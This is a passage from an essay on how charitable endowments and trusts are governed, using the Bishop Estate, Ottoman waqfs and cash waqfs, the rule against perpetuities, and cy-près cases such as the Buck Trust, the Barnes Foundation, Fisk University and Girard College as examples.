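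In the ten years before the essay, the trustees received just over $40 million in fees, about a tenth of the $400 million in losses and reserves that Matsumoto counted. Honest trustees can lose money too, so one can't attribute the whole amount to self-interest. But the comparison suggests that the estate's size attracted people who wanted pay and influence, and that the estate may have lost more through their lack of skill than through their fees.

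Even with these findings, removing the trustees was slow. One probate judge would not decide whether to suspend them without a full trial. The IRS then threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless all five left permanently. Losing the exemption could have cost the estate more than $500 million before interest. On 6 May 1999 Judge Weil removed Lindsey in a case brought by two fellow trustees, Jervis and Oswald Stender. The next day another judge temporarily replaced the whole board. By the end of the year the trustees had all resigned or been removed by the court. The justices had picked Stender almost by accident, after deadlocking over other candidates, and King and colleagues considered him the only trustee who was up to the job.

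The threat to revoke the estate's tax exemption worked, but carrying it out would have punished the schools for what their trustees had done. The estate paid $13.4 million in back taxes (Daysog, 2000, *Kamehameha Schools completes its deal with IRS*) and kept its exemption. The trustees lost their posts but fared fairly well in the state's lawsuit, in which the attorney general accused them of taking excessive pay and losing more than $200 million on investments. Under a settlement, the estate's insurer paid the schools about $15 million, and the former trustees received about $4 million towards their legal bills (Daysog, 2000, *IRS OKs ex-trustees settlement*). The suit ended without a ruling on whether their pay had been excessive. Prosecutors had also charged Peters and Wong, but the courts dismissed the charges.

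The reforms changed how trustees are paid and chosen. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 310* (1998) replaced the percentage scale for charitable trustees' pay with whatever is "reasonable under the circumstances", although a founder's own terms on pay still override this in existing trusts. Most of the justices stopped choosing trustees. Since 2000, a screening committee of at least seven people has proposed three candidates for each vacancy and invited public comment, and the probate court has chosen the trustee. The state also set up a permanent group to regulate charities, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017).

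### Allegations in Karnataka

One large case in India involved accusations against a supervisor, the waqf board of Karnataka state. In March 2012 Anwar Manippady, chairman of the Karnataka State Minorities Commission, gave the chief minister a report on the board's land. It alleged that 27,000 acres, almost half of the land under the board's control, had been misappropriated or illegally allocated, and that politicians and board members had worked with criminal property dealers to transfer it for a fraction of its market value.

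The report valued the land at 2 trillion rupees, then about $39 billion, or around $1.4 million an acre. That is a price for city land, so the total depends heavily on how much of the land was urban. Manippady recommended a further investigation and a task force to recover the property, and the income tax department began an inquiry. His commission was an official body but not a court, and it could not convict anyone, so the acreage, the valuation and the claims of collusion remain serious allegations.

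### How common abuse is

Scandals are a biased sample. Newspapers don't report on boards that do their job properly, and few endowments are as rich or as politically exposed as the Bishop Estate. Official penalties suggest that abuse is much rarer. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission disqualified about one trustee for every 6,800 registered charities in 2025-26. But this is a minimum, because the Commission formally investigates so few charities. The Bishop trustees would not have appeared in such a count before 1999 either, even though a court's master carried out a yearly review.

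The best systematic evidence is about private benefits that founders wrote into their deeds. Adıgüzel and Kuran sampled Istanbul deeds from the whole register, rather than picking out scandals, and found that benefits for founders and their families were normal. The deeds are not evidence of how often mutawallis took more than the founder had allowed.

The evidence on pay is thinner. Private foundation trustees whose fees depended on investment earnings generally received less than $100,000 a year, according to unnamed sources in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Trustees Who Run Hawaii's Bishop Estate, the Rewards Are Influence*. That article was written before most of the ousted trustees joined the Bishop board. The Bishop trustees averaged $900,000 a year in the mid-1990s. Their pay was far above the usual range, even allowing for inflation and the estate's size, so it is a poor guide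 to what trustees elsewhere take.

Figures on returns can't show whether trustees are enriching themselves or managing badly in other ways. In 2006 the Sachar Committee, which the Indian government had appointed to study the condition of the country's Muslims, reported that about 490,000 waqf properties brought in 1.63 billion rupees a year, around 3,300 rupees each. It estimated that good management could raise the total to 120 billion, which would mean the properties were earning 1.4 percent of their potential. That estimate assumed a return of 10 percent, which is optimistic for property that includes mosques and graveyards. But even if the true potential were a tenth as large, the waqfs would be losing more than 80 percent of it through some mixture of rents set long ago, squatters, neglect and corruption.

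Klick and Sitkoff measured the cost of poor control in the American trust that owns a controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The company's share price jumped in 2002 when the trustees planned to sell the stake, and fell after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them. They estimated from these movements that the trust's agency costs were roughly $850 million. The trustees had not taken any of this money, and the attorney general, who supervised the trust, blocked the sale.

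The Bishop Estate, now called Kamehameha Schools, has better rules than it once did. Trustees may earn at most $186,928 a year from a fixed retainer and a fee for each meeting, according to a recruitment notice in Hawai'i Free Press, *Search is on for a new KSBE Trustee* (2025). This is less than a fifth of what their predecessors took in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, and it does not rise with the estate's revenue. A chief executive runs the organisation, so trustees can no longer claim to be doing several full-time jobs. The estate aims to spend 4 percent of its endowment's five-year value each year, according to Kamehameha Schools' *Investment Management*, and outsiders can check its spending against that figure.

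Trustee appointments are also harder to manipulate. Members of the Trustee Screening Committee certify that they have no family ties to the candidates and receive no pay that a candidate controls. Trustees serve five years and can be reappointed once. The sitting trustees asked for future terms of fifteen years, but the probate court refused in its *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (Circuit Court of the First Circuit, State of Hawaiʻi, 2025). The court also kept trustees and the chief executive off the screening committee, because the princess had not given them any part in choosing their successors.

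The new system still depends on the probate court, since beneficiaries have no vote. They can comment, but few do. Before the 2025 order, the court's masters asked for views on how to choose trustees, advertising in eight newspapers and writing to alumni and Hawaiian organisations. They received 37 written comments, in a state with about 136,000 Native Hawaiians under 25.

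## Instructions that cannot be changed

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop gave no instructions about her trustees' pay, and a century later they were taking about $1 million a year each. A founder who fears such abuse can write tighter rules. If she orders her kitchen to serve a hundred bowls of soup a day, anyone can check whether it does. A manager told to help the poor as he thinks best can hire his cousin as an adviser and claim that this serves the poor. But a manager who must spend the money on soup can't pay for a doctor, even if the poor come to need one more.

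Strict rules do less good the faster the world changes. Suppose an endowment earns 1,000 coins a year. Under strict rules, the manager can steal only 50 coins a year, but the service the founder prescribed becomes slightly less useful each year. With wide discretion, he steals 200 coins a year and spends the other 800 on whatever is most useful at the time. Strict rules do more good than discretion for about 170 years if the prescribed service loses 0.1 percent of its usefulness each year, but for only about 17 years if it loses 1 percent.

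Since the endowment has no end date, discretion would eventually do better than strict rules at either speed of change. But a manager with wide powers can lose the whole endowment more easily than one who may not sell anything. If discretion brought a 1 percent chance of this every year, strict rules would do better on average, however long the endowment lasted, even in the faster-changing world. The founder has to guess whether her instructions will go out of date before a manager with wide powers ruins the endowment.

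Kuran argues that founders in the early Islamic world had good reason to prefer strict rules. Most people died in an economy much like the one they were born into, so founders worried more about theft than obsolescence. Rulers also wanted waqfs to keep supplying services. Founders of family waqfs had mixed motives, because flexibility could make their families richer but might also let later managers take risks or favour the wrong relatives. Once Muslims regarded the strict rules as sacred, anyone who proposed relaxing them seemed to be attacking Islam.

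The law on leases illustrates the dilemma. Classical Islamic law limited leases of waqf buildings to one year and of waqf land to three, which made it harder for a mutawalli to let property at a low rent for decades. But a tenant who might have to leave within a year had little reason to repair the building. Mutawallis and tenants got round the limits by signing long contracts with breaks of a few days at intervals. Tenants probably took better care of the buildings as a result, but over the generations some of their families claimed to own the buildings.

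### Static perpetuity

One literal meaning of "waqf" is "to stop". Under static perpetuity, the law was supposed to stop both confiscation and any departure from the founder's wishes. Founders had great freedom to choose a purpose before they made the deed. They endowed mosques, schools, picnics for a guild, the growing of rare roses and the care of storks. Once the deed was made, not even the founder could ordinarily change the purpose.

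Kuran imagines a richly endowed caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants, that stands empty two centuries later because the trade routes have shifted. Unless the founder had allowed for this, the mutawalli could not spend the income on running a port, or even on another caravanserai along the new route. The income would maintain the empty building at first and eventually go to something like a shelter or a soup kitchen. Jurists had made the poor the final beneficiary of every waqf, probably because they foresaw this problem.

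Naming the poor as final beneficiary also gave mutawallis some unintended freedom. Because there would always be poor people to receive the income, a deed was valid even if the founder described her purpose in a few words, and a short deed left later mutawallis more discretion. Some historians have blamed the same rule for encouraging idleness, because it would have moved more and more money into poor relief. Kuran thinks this possible, and notes that charitable kitchens in late eighteenth-century Istanbul, a city of about 700,000, fed up to 30,000 people a day. But founders generally set up such kitchens to feed people, so the figure is weak evidence about waqfs whose original purpose had failed.

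A founder could choose a temporary purpose, such as helping the victims of a particular flood. Once they had recovered, the mutawalli could help the victims of the next flood or of another disaster. He could not build a dam to prevent floods, because the founder had not asked for one.

The same literal reading applied to daily management. If the founder had forgotten to provide for repairs, the mutawalli could not, in principle, trim the staff's wages to pay for them. If she had written that a farm was to grow cabbages, he could not plant apple trees. Where she had said nothing about an expense, he had to assume that she would have refused it. The typical Ottoman deed contained a standard list of changes that the mutawalli could make, but he could use the list only once unless the founder had said otherwise. A waqf founded in 1600 and reorganised in 1650 would have to follow the 1650 rules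 from then on.

Adıgüzel and Kuran explain that the law required each waqf to have a single founder, so neighbours could not pool their savings to set one up. Existing waqfs could not combine their income unless their founders had provided for it. If ten small waqfs each maintained a stretch of water pipe, one large organisation might have done the work more cheaply, but the ten mutawallis had no power to create it.

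In 1789, 237 years after Hurrem founded her complex in Jerusalem, known as the Haseki Sultan waqf, some employees wanted the mutawalli to hire a money changer because the waqf was handling more and more money. He declined because the deed did not provide for the post, though this probably did the waqf's kitchen little harm.

Hurrem's deed was strict about staff but vague about who should benefit, and the vagueness did more harm. By the eighteenth century some of the richest families in Jerusalem drew income from the waqf. An Ottoman governor got himself on to the payroll and used the waqf to reward his supporters. The government in Istanbul repeatedly tried to shorten the list of recipients, but after each attempt the managers started adding people again.

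### Cash waqfs

Early waqf rules required founders to endow land or buildings, partly because money is easier to waste. This shut out moneylenders and others who wanted to protect wealth they held in cash. They began to found cash waqfs, which lent out their capital and spent the interest on the founder's purpose. The first appeared as early as the eighth century, but they became common only under the Ottomans. By the sixteenth century they made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs, although most were small.

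Borrowers welcomed cash waqfs because no banks offered consumer loans and moneylenders charged extra for the risk of working outside the strict law. Cash waqfs also suited founders who wanted to fund something whose cost they expected to stay the same, such as a teacher's salary.

Critics objected that cash waqfs broke Islamic law by endowing movable property and by charging interest. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca, 2010) traces the argument through the Hanafi school of law, which the Ottomans followed. The early Hanafi jurist al-Shaybani had allowed people to endow movable goods where this was the local custom. Another, Zufer, had allowed them to endow money if the waqf invested it in a business partnership and spent its share of the profit. In the sixteenth century a senior judge, Civizade, attacked cash waqfs, and the empire's chief jurist, Abussuud Efendi, defended them. Their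 followers argued for more than a century without settling the matter, while the state let cash waqfs continue.

Kuran writes that the defenders of cash waqfs cited only their popularity as proof of their usefulness, and did not rely on scripture or law. In the courts of Bursa, however, trustees did cite jurists. In 1676 Mehmed Ali endowed 50 grus (a silver coin) for a yearly banquet for poor Muslims. He then sued for the return of his money, as founders customarily did to make their deeds binding, and argued that the leading jurists did not accept cash waqfs. The trustee replied that the jurist Zufer did, and the judge ruled that the waqf was valid and irrevocable.

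Lenders used legal devices to avoid charging interest openly. In the most common one, the borrower pledged his house to the waqf and paid rent to go on living in it until he repaid the loan. Cizakca examined the accounts of 1,563 cash waqfs from 1667 to 1805 and found that all but four earned a steady 9 to 12 percent, so in economic terms they were charging interest. Some modern scholars of Islamic law maintain that the waqfs were taking a share of the borrowers' profits, which the law allows, but such payments should have risen and fallen with business.

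In 1785, for example, a cash waqf in the Orhan Gazi district of Bursa lent 2,729 grus to 20 people and earned 257.5 grus, or 9.4 percent. The trustee spent 86.5 grus on residents' taxes, religious recitations, candles, his own pay and other expenses, and added the remaining 171 to the capital. Three gifts from other waqfs, totaling 185 grus, had also gone into that capital. Cizakca often found such transfers and has no satisfactory explanation for them. They suggest that small waqfs pooled money more often than Kuran's account implies, unless the founders' deeds had provided for the transfers.

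Founders usually fixed the lending rate in the deed. One eighteenth-century founder required his waqf to lend at exactly 10 percent, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. Kuran suggests that founders saw a fixed rate as part of making the gift permanent, since it would always cover the expenses they had prescribed. The trouble came when market rates were higher. Cizakca compared the average return of the Bursa waqfs with rates in Istanbul, most of which he took from the letters of French merchants:

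| Year (Bursa / Istanbul) | Bursa cash waqfs | Istanbul market |
|---|---|---|
| 1555 / 1555 | 10.8% | 20% |
| 1667 / 1672 | 10.8% | 25% |
| 1692 / 1698 | 10.8% | 20% |
| 1749 / 1748 | 11.5% | 10% |

Suppose a trustee in the 1690s borrowed 1,000 grus from his own waqf at 10.8 percent and lent it to the public at 20 percent. The waqf would receive 108 grus a year and he would keep 92. If he lent to a money changer instead, at the 12 to 13 percent that French merchants reported, he would keep about 17. If the founder had let the waqf charge the market rate, it could have earned the full 200 grus. The fixed rate was supposed to protect the waqf's income, but it let trustees keep money the waqf could have earned.

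Trustees in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs. In 1785 Ahmet Efendi managed six waqfs in one district for a total salary of 50.5 grus and had borrowed 79 grus from four of them. If he had lent this money on at the margins of the 1690s, he could have made about 7 grus a year, a useful addition to his pay. His predecessor had borrowed only 14 grus in 1767. In a wider sample, trustees became more important as borrowers between 1749 and 1823.

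The evidence that the trustees lent the money to others is weaker. Cizakca infers it from the gap in rates and from the French letters. But the registers name borrowers only from 1749, and by then the only market rate he has for the period had fallen below the Bursa rate. He suggests that the trustees' lending may have helped bring the market rate down. That is possible, but if the gap had closed, Ahmet Efendi may have had little to gain by lending the money to others.

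The fixed rates also helped ordinary borrowers. Cizakca estimates that about 6,600 people, around a tenth of Bursa's population, borrowed from the city's cash waqfs in 1767. In Cyprus, one trustee was accused of fraud in court for lending to the poor at 20 or 30 percent when the founder had set a limit of 10 percent. A higher rate might have earned more for the waqf's purpose, but the extra money would have come from poor borrowers.

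Of the 761 cash waqfs that Cizakca could follow through the Bursa registers, 148, or 19 percent, survived for more than a century. This is a minimum, because clerks often left out the district names he needed to trace them. Kuran attributes the low figure to the fixed rates, while Cizakca stresses growth in capital. In a sample of 36 long-lived waqfs, 29 had added to their original capital by saving income or through gifts from other waqfs. But he does not give the same figure for waqfs that disappeared, and those that lasted longest also had the most time to grow. It is also unclear whether cash waqfs were unusually fragile, because no one knows how many waqfs of land and buildings lasted a century. Cizakca blames state policy most for the final disappearance of cash waqfs, although fixed rates had also left them unable to compete with other lenders.

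### How far managers could bend the rules

Some historians think that mutawallis and qadis got round static perpetuity so often that it did little harm. Kuran himself presents much of their evidence. Founders quite often allowed mutawallis to sell an asset or exchange it for another (istibdal). Miriam Hoexter studied an Algerian waqf that benefited Mecca and Medina. Its managers had this power, and between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries they enlarged the endowment by shrewdly buying, selling and exchanging property. Ronald Jennings found that some founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon told their mutawallis to use their own judgement in business. The courts there also let waqfs make repairs and adjust payments to market conditions.

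Haim Gerber describes a richly endowed seventeenth-century mosque whose congregation had moved away. Someone asked a Palestinian jurist whether the endowment could go to another mosque. He answered that the law left room for interpretation, which in practice made a reasonable transfer legitimate.

The Algerian waqf fits Kuran's account quite well, because he accepts that founders could grant discretion in advance. Gerber's mosque is harder for him to explain, because it was in much the same position as the empty caravanserai and the jurist consulted neither the deed nor the founder's intentions.

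Kuran replies that such changes were possible but difficult and risky. Only some schools of Islamic law allowed exchanges, and those schools restricted them. If the founder had not permitted sales, a mutawalli could sell a property only if it had stopped earning anything. He also risked a lawsuit from the founder's relatives, who might inherit the property if they could persuade a court to dissolve the waqf. A dispute could depend on the meaning of a single conjunction, and the outcome was hard to predict because some qadis followed the founder's exact words while others looked for the intention behind them.

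Bending the rules also helped thieves. A qadi who could approve a sensible exchange could also take a bribe to let the mutawalli swap the waqf's good farm for his uncle's poor one. In Egypt in the early sixteenth century, a judge ruled that the land under the al-Azhar complex could be sold to someone who wanted to build a mansion. Kuran adds that when even honest managers had to break rules to do their jobs, people lost respect for the law. It must also have become harder to tell honest managers from dishonest ones.

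Kuran's last argument is that a mutawalli who expected the qadi to refuse a change, or who feared a lawsuit, would not have applied for it, so historians would find no record of it. He is right that a collection of flexible judgements cannot show how many useful changes never happened, but the same gap in the records prevents him from showing that there were many.

Any change in the lending rates of Bursa's cash waqfs would appear in the registers. Almost all of these waqfs kept earning 9 to 12 percent in a period when the market rate in Istanbul reached 25 percent. Most mutawallis therefore either obeyed the deed on lending rates or hid their disobedience well.

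Kuran also points to the nineteenth century, when new city governments took over services that waqfs had provided. Istanbul's began work in 1856. Waqfs had piped water to public fountains, but residents now wanted it in their homes, which required much more coordination. The takeover is weaker evidence, since European governments promoted the new city governments partly to gain influence, and the region's rulers had long wanted the waqfs' revenue. Later reforms are stronger evidence. A modern waqf is a legal person, often with a board that can sell assets, move money into repairs and adjust the waqf's goals.

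### The English rule against perpetuities

English trusts could be rigid too, and Kuran describes the difference as one of degree. But English judges began much earlier to limit how long a dead owner could control private property. From 1285 a landowner could use a grant called a fee tail to tie land to his descendants forever. Judges later let the current holder break the fee tail by deliberately losing a sham lawsuit. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* describes the next few centuries as a struggle in which landowners kept finding new ways to tie up property and judges kept finding ways to stop them.

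The rule against perpetuities came out of this struggle, and the courts developed it mainly between 1682 and 1833. It voids a gift that depends on a future event unless the event is certain to happen, or to become impossible, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift takes effect. (The law makes an allowance for pregnancy.) Suppose a man leaves money in trust for his daughter, and after her death for those of her children who reach 21. This gift is valid because, within 21 years of the daughter's death, each child will have either reached 21 or died. If he had chosen 25, the gift to the children would fail, because his daughter might have another child and die before that child was four.

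Dukeminier and Krier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, explain the reasoning behind this period. A father could judge which of his living relatives were likely to waste the family's land, but he knew nothing about people who were not yet born. Judges therefore limited his control of the property to the lives of people he could have known, plus the time it took the next generation to grow up.

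The rule applies to private trusts, while charitable ones are exempt within limits. *West Virginia Code §36-1A*, for example, exempts a future gift to a charity only if the property passes to it from another charity or a public body. If a family holds the property first, the ordinary time limit applies.

English-derived law also came to treat the founder's investments differently from the founder's purpose. A mutawalli usually had to keep the farm or shop he had received, whereas modern trustees can normally sell one investment and buy another. Even if the founder forbids a sale, a court can permit it when unforeseen events threaten the purpose of the trust. Joseph Pulitzer's trust required his trustees to keep their investment in the *New York World* newspaper, but when the paper failed, a New York court let them sell it in 1931.

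Under an English decision of 1841, the beneficiaries of a private trust can also end it early if they are all adults and all agree. American courts have traditionally also required that this not defeat an important purpose of the founder. Neither rule helps much when some beneficiaries have not been born, because they cannot consent.

The rule against perpetuities produced some absurd results. For instance, courts struck down gifts because they assumed that a woman of seventy might have another child. In 1947 Pennsylvania became the first state to judge a gift by what actually happened rather than by what might conceivably happen. Many other states later adopted a model law with a waiting period of 90 years. In England, the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* set a single period of 125 years. According to Oxford University Press, this period applies to most trusts that took effect from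 6 April 2010.

Many American states have gone much further, largely because of tax. In 1986 Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted transfers up to a limit, which by 2023 had risen to almost $26 million for a married couple. Money within the exemption can stay in a trust, free of federal estate tax, for as long as state law lets the trust last. States that wanted the business of managing such trusts therefore had a reason to remove their time limits, and by 2003 at least 17 jurisdictions had abolished the rule against perpetuities for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. Dukeminier and Krier noted that few people had shown interest in perpetual trusts before the tax. They feared that states were abolishing the rule without considering whether it was a good rule.

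States have continued to let trusts last longer. West Virginia raised its limit from 90 years to 1,000 for trusts created from 1 July 2025, unless the founder chooses a shorter period. Minnesota raised its limit to 500 years a month later. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a law firm's guide, reports that more than 30 other states already allowed trusts to last longer than 90 years. New York is an exception, and FindLaw's *EPT § 9-1.1 Rule against perpetuities* still listed the rule in the state's code in January 2026.

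South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and by the end of 2020 trust companies there were managing more than $367 billion. Their trustees can usually change investments much more freely than a mutawalli could, so these trusts are unlikely to have to keep an unproductive farm. But the founder's choice of beneficiaries, and the conditions on which they receive money, may bind people born centuries later. Cronan expects the trusts will inevitably need changes as they age. The oldest trusts created under the 1983 law are only 43 years old, so the courts have had little chance to find out how many changes they will need.

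## When courts may change a charity's purpose

Charitable trusts could last forever long before South Dakota allowed perpetual private trusts, and judges have had centuries to work out when to change them. They do this mainly through cy-près, the power to redirect a trust whose purpose has failed. The name comes from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible", but the idea is older. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, describes a man in the Roman Empire who left a city money for yearly games in his memory, although such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it would be unjust for the man's heirs to get the money back, so he advised them and the city's leading citizens to find a lawful way to commemorate the man.

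### A case step by step

Suppose a woman died in 1930 and left money in trust to treat children with polio in her city. Sixty years later the city has no polio patients, and the trustees want to treat other diseases. Under the American procedure described in Tait's *Keeping Promises and Meeting Needs* (2018), the trustees petition a court and notify the attorney general, who has a right to be heard. In Vermont, the attorney general or any interested person can also start the case, according to Vermont Statutes Online's *Cy pres* (2009).

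The court checks that the trust is a valid charity and that the founder did not say what should happen if her purpose failed. If she named a second charity to take the money, the court normally follows her instructions.

The trustees must then show that the purpose has failed, which under the traditional American rule means that it has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Treating polio is clearly impossible in a city without polio, but Tait found that neither judges nor scholars agree on what "impracticable" means. In 2007 Iowa's Supreme Court applied cy-près to a trust for a garden and fountain after the city demolished the garden for a development.

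Traditionally, the trustees must also prove that the founder had a general charitable intention, for example to help sick children in general and not only those with polio. If she meant to help only children with polio, the trust fails and the money goes to her heirs. Wills seldom make this clear, and *Beyond Donor Intent* points out that the question can lead to litigation, since the heirs gain if the trustees lose. Judges have usually found a general intention.

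Finally, the court chooses a new purpose as near as possible to the old one. If a charity was founded to treat a disease that paralyses children, treating another such disease would be a better choice than opening a children's library. The attorney general and the heirs can object to the plan, but a child with asthma who might have benefited from a different plan usually has no standing to object.

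### Changing the means but not the purpose

Trustees often need to change only how a charity works. If the polio trust's deed told them to invest only in railway bonds, they could ask to buy other investments without changing its purpose. Mills (2026), in *Administrative Schemes for Charities*, describes this as the difference between ends and means. In England, the court or the Charity Commission can change an administrative term whenever this is "expedient", meaning roughly advantageous and suited to the circumstances. In 1910, for example, a court let a girls' school stop requiring its headmistress to belong to the Church of England, so that the school could receive government grants. But the area a charity serves and the people it may help usually count as part of its purpose.

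American courts call their version of this power "deviation". They can use it when circumstances the founder did not foresee get in the way of the purpose. They need not find a general charitable intention (Lopez 2009, *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*). Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* cites the criticism that deviation is so much easier to get that judges can decide a case simply by calling a restriction administrative.

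The distinction is hardest to draw when the founder cared as much about the means as the end. Mills says English judges should be very reluctant to alter arrangements that were integral to a founder's design. In *Dasji v Bhudia* (2026), the High Court also refused to consider witnesses' opinions about what a founder would want if he were still alive, because they were speculative. American cy-près cases often depend on this kind of speculation.

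### How the test became looser

English judges inherited two versions of cy-près, one in which they tried to carry out the donor's intention and another in which they acted for the Crown and could ignore it. In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), a court diverted the money from a trust for Jewish education, which was then unlawful in England, to a Christian preacher.

Ryan suggests that results like this put American judges off cy-près. After independence, many states also repealed English statutes, including the Statute of Charitable Uses of 1601. In 1819 the US Supreme Court wrongly decided that courts had no power over charitable trusts without that statute, which made such trusts invalid in Virginia and several other states. It reversed itself in 1844, in a case about the will of Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker. Many judges still distrusted cy-près. In 1857 a Georgia court called it "odious"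 and refused to use it to rewrite a trust for sending slaves to Liberia. Twenty-one American jurisdictions applied cy-près for the first time between 1900 and 1950, as judges gave more weight to public welfare.

The Uniform Trust Code of 2000 loosened the test in three ways. A court can now act if a purpose has become "wasteful", the court presumes that the founder had a general charitable intention, and the new purpose need only be consistent with the founder's charitable purposes. In Vermont's version, a clause that returns the property to the founder or the founder's family overrides cy-près only if the trust is less than 21 years old, or if the founder is alive to take the property back. The heirs of the woman who founded the polio trust would therefore get nothing after sixty years, even if her will had promised them the money.

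English law goes further by allowing a change even when the purpose has not failed. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, it is enough that the purpose no longer provides a "suitable and effective" use of the property, judged by the spirit of the gift and by current social and economic conditions. Trustees must seek a change when the conditions for one are met. When choosing the new purpose, the court or the Charity Commission must consider how close it is to the old one and whether it would be useful today.

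Ryan collected the published American opinions on cy-près up to 2019 and found that courts gradually became more willing to apply it. They were especially likely to apply it to educational and medical trusts, and less likely when heirs or other private parties had a claim to the property. Because the collection includes only disputes that led to a published opinion, it provides little evidence about trustees who put up with an outdated purpose because a lawsuit would have cost too much.

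### The Buck Trust: too much money for one county

Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow, died in 1975 in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. She left most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate's main asset was 69,156 shares in an oil company. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) puts their value for tax at about $11.7 million. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts the bequest at $7.6 million. The lower figure works out to about $110 a share, within the range at which the stock had been trading, so the two figures are probably different valuations of the same shares.

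In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the trust's stake worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had grown to about $450 million, or nearly $2,000 for each of Marin's 227,000 residents.

The San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five counties, was responsible for distributing the Buck Trust's income. The foundation wrote in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it was giving far more to Marin than to its other four counties combined. In January 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the income in those counties. It argued that the trust's growth, Marin's wealth and the greater needs elsewhere made it impracticable and inefficient to spend everything in one county, though it did not claim that Marin had run out of needs. John Simon, a law professor on its side, called the increase in value a "posthumous surprise" and asked whether Buck would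 not have wanted to share it with Marin's neighbours.

The foundation had weakened its own case. It had known about the higher value when it accepted the trust, and a consultant it hired had concluded that no amount of giving was likely to meet all of a community's legitimate needs. To show that the money would do more good elsewhere, it had its own staff testify that its grants in Marin had been inefficient, which infuriated the charities that had received them. Judge Homer Thompson also refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties.

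After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned. Forty-six objectors who wanted the money spent more widely continued the case, so the judge still had to rule. On 15 August 1986 he refused to apply cy-près, finding that Buck had meant the money for Marin however much it was worth. Nobody appealed, and California's higher courts never decided whether a large enough difference in need could make a purpose impracticable. The lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took over the grants.

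The Uniform Trust Code would probably not have changed the result. Tait explains that a purpose is wasteful when the funds far exceed what it needs, but Buck's purpose covered almost any charitable work in the county, so it could use a great deal of money. Her trustees would have had a better chance under current English law, which allows a change when the area a founder chose is no longer suitable.

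### Barnes and Fisk: too little money

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by artists such as Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he set up a foundation in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to teach people about art. After he died in 1951, his trust deed required the pictures to stay exactly where they hung. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, and it asked the local court that supervises trusts to let it move the gallery to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations had offered to help it raise $150 million if the court agreed.

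Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in December 2004. He applied deviation rather than cy-près because he treated the gallery's location as a means of achieving Barnes's educational purpose. He accepted that the foundation could not raise enough by selling its other property, and that moving was the least drastic change that would save it. The new gallery opened in 2012 with the pictures arranged as Barnes had left them.

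Ott's reasoning can be challenged, because Barnes had been so specific about where his pictures should hang that the arrangement may have been integral to his design. The offer of help also depended on the move, so the judge could not compare the new gallery with one in Merion with the same support. In an earlier opinion, of January 2004, he complained that the attorney general, who alone had the authority to demand information about alternatives, had backed the foundation before the hearings began. Leslie notes that students, neighbours and others spent more than a decade trying to stop the move through the courts, at a cost of millions of dollars.

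Fisk University's dispute over Georgia O'Keeffe's gift also began with a shortage of money. In 1949 O'Keeffe gave Fisk, a historically Black university in Nashville, 101 works from the collection of her late husband, Alfred Stieglitz. She forbade any sale and required Fisk to keep the works together and to paint the gallery walls white or another light colour of her choice. She did not say what should happen if Fisk could no longer afford to look after them.

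The trial judge rejected Fisk's deal to sell one painting to the Georgia O'Keeffe Museum because it conflicted with O'Keeffe's wishes. In 2008 he decided that O'Keeffe had no general charitable intention, since she had not meant Fisk to profit from the art. That ruled out cy-près and helped the museum, which now claimed the whole collection as O'Keeffe's heir. An appeals court reversed him in 2009, finding that O'Keeffe had been carrying out Stieglitz's will, which allowed gifts only to nonprofit organisations, and that she had kept no right to take the works back. It also removed the museum from the case. Leslie adds that O'Keeffe never knew of the foundation whose claim the museum had inherited, because the foundation arose from a dispute over her will after her death.

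Tennessee's attorney general kept changing his account of what O'Keeffe had wanted. First he said she had meant the art to benefit the people of Tennessee, so it had to stay in Nashville. Later he argued that Fisk could now comply with her conditions. Finally he argued that her main aim had been to prevent a sale. Leslie concludes that he would have taken any position that kept the art in the city.

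In November 2011 the appeals court let Fisk sell a half share in the collection to the Crystal Bridges Museum in Arkansas for $30 million, with each institution showing it half the time. It also struck out an order requiring Fisk to reserve $20 million of the money to care for the art.

The courts overrode Barnes's and O'Keeffe's instructions but enforced Buck's, although hers were less detailed. The Barnes Foundation and Fisk could argue that they might not survive without a change, while the San Francisco Foundation could argue only that other people needed the money more.

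### Girard College and racial restrictions

Stephen Girard, whose will was the subject of the Supreme Court's 1844 ruling, left money to the city of Philadelphia to run a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. In *Pennsylvania v. Board of Directors of City Trusts* (1957), the Court held that the board running the school, Girard College, was a state agency. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people the equal protection of the laws, so the board had violated it by rejecting applicants because they were Black.

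A Pennsylvania court responded by replacing the board with private trustees so that the school could keep following Girard's will. In *Pennsylvania v. Brown* (1968), a federal appeals court ruled that the replacement was also unconstitutional, because a state court had acted to preserve the racial restriction. Girard College admitted its first Black pupils later that year. Because the ruling rested on the Constitution rather than cy-près, no judge had to find that Girard would have accepted them.

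When the Constitution barred a charity from discriminating, the charity itself sometimes ended. Gary describes a park in Macon, Georgia, that a donor had reserved for white people. After Black residents won the right to use the park, the Georgia courts held that the restriction could not be enforced, but also that the donor had no general charitable intention, so the land went to his heirs and the whole city lost the park. The US Supreme Court let this result stand in 1970.

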